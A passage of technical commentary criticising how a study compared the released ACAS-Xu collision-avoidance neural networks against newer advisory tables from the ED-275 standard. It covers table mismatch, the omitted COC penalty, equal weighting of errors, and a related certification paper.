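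The main problem with the comparison is that the released networks were trained on a different table. That table had 24 million states for each previous advisory, while the new tables have about 90 million. Boniol and colleagues cite the 2020 standard ED-275 as a source for the new tables and note that it is licensed to ONERA, where some of them work. The new tables are therefore probably the ones in that standard, which appeared more than three years after the Reluplex study. If engineers moved the boundary between weak and strong turns in the meantime, a network that reproduced the old table perfectly would now be counted as wrong near that boundary.

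The test may also have lowered the agreement. Each network covers a single value of τ, and the paper does not say whether the comparison used only the table's states for that value. The 2018 design adds a penalty to the networks' COC scores in flight. If the test left it out, a network could advise COC too often after a turn, but this cannot explain the lowest figure, 57.44%, because the penalty does not apply when the previous advisory was COC.

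The percentages also weight all errors equally, so advising a weak left turn instead of a strong left counts the same as advising a right turn or no turn. A breakdown by type of error would show how many of the disagreements could be dangerous.

Training new networks on the new tables would be a fairer test of what networks can do. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* comes close because it trains its networks on tables that it treats as part of the standard. However, it measures agreement at different distances but not separately for turns.
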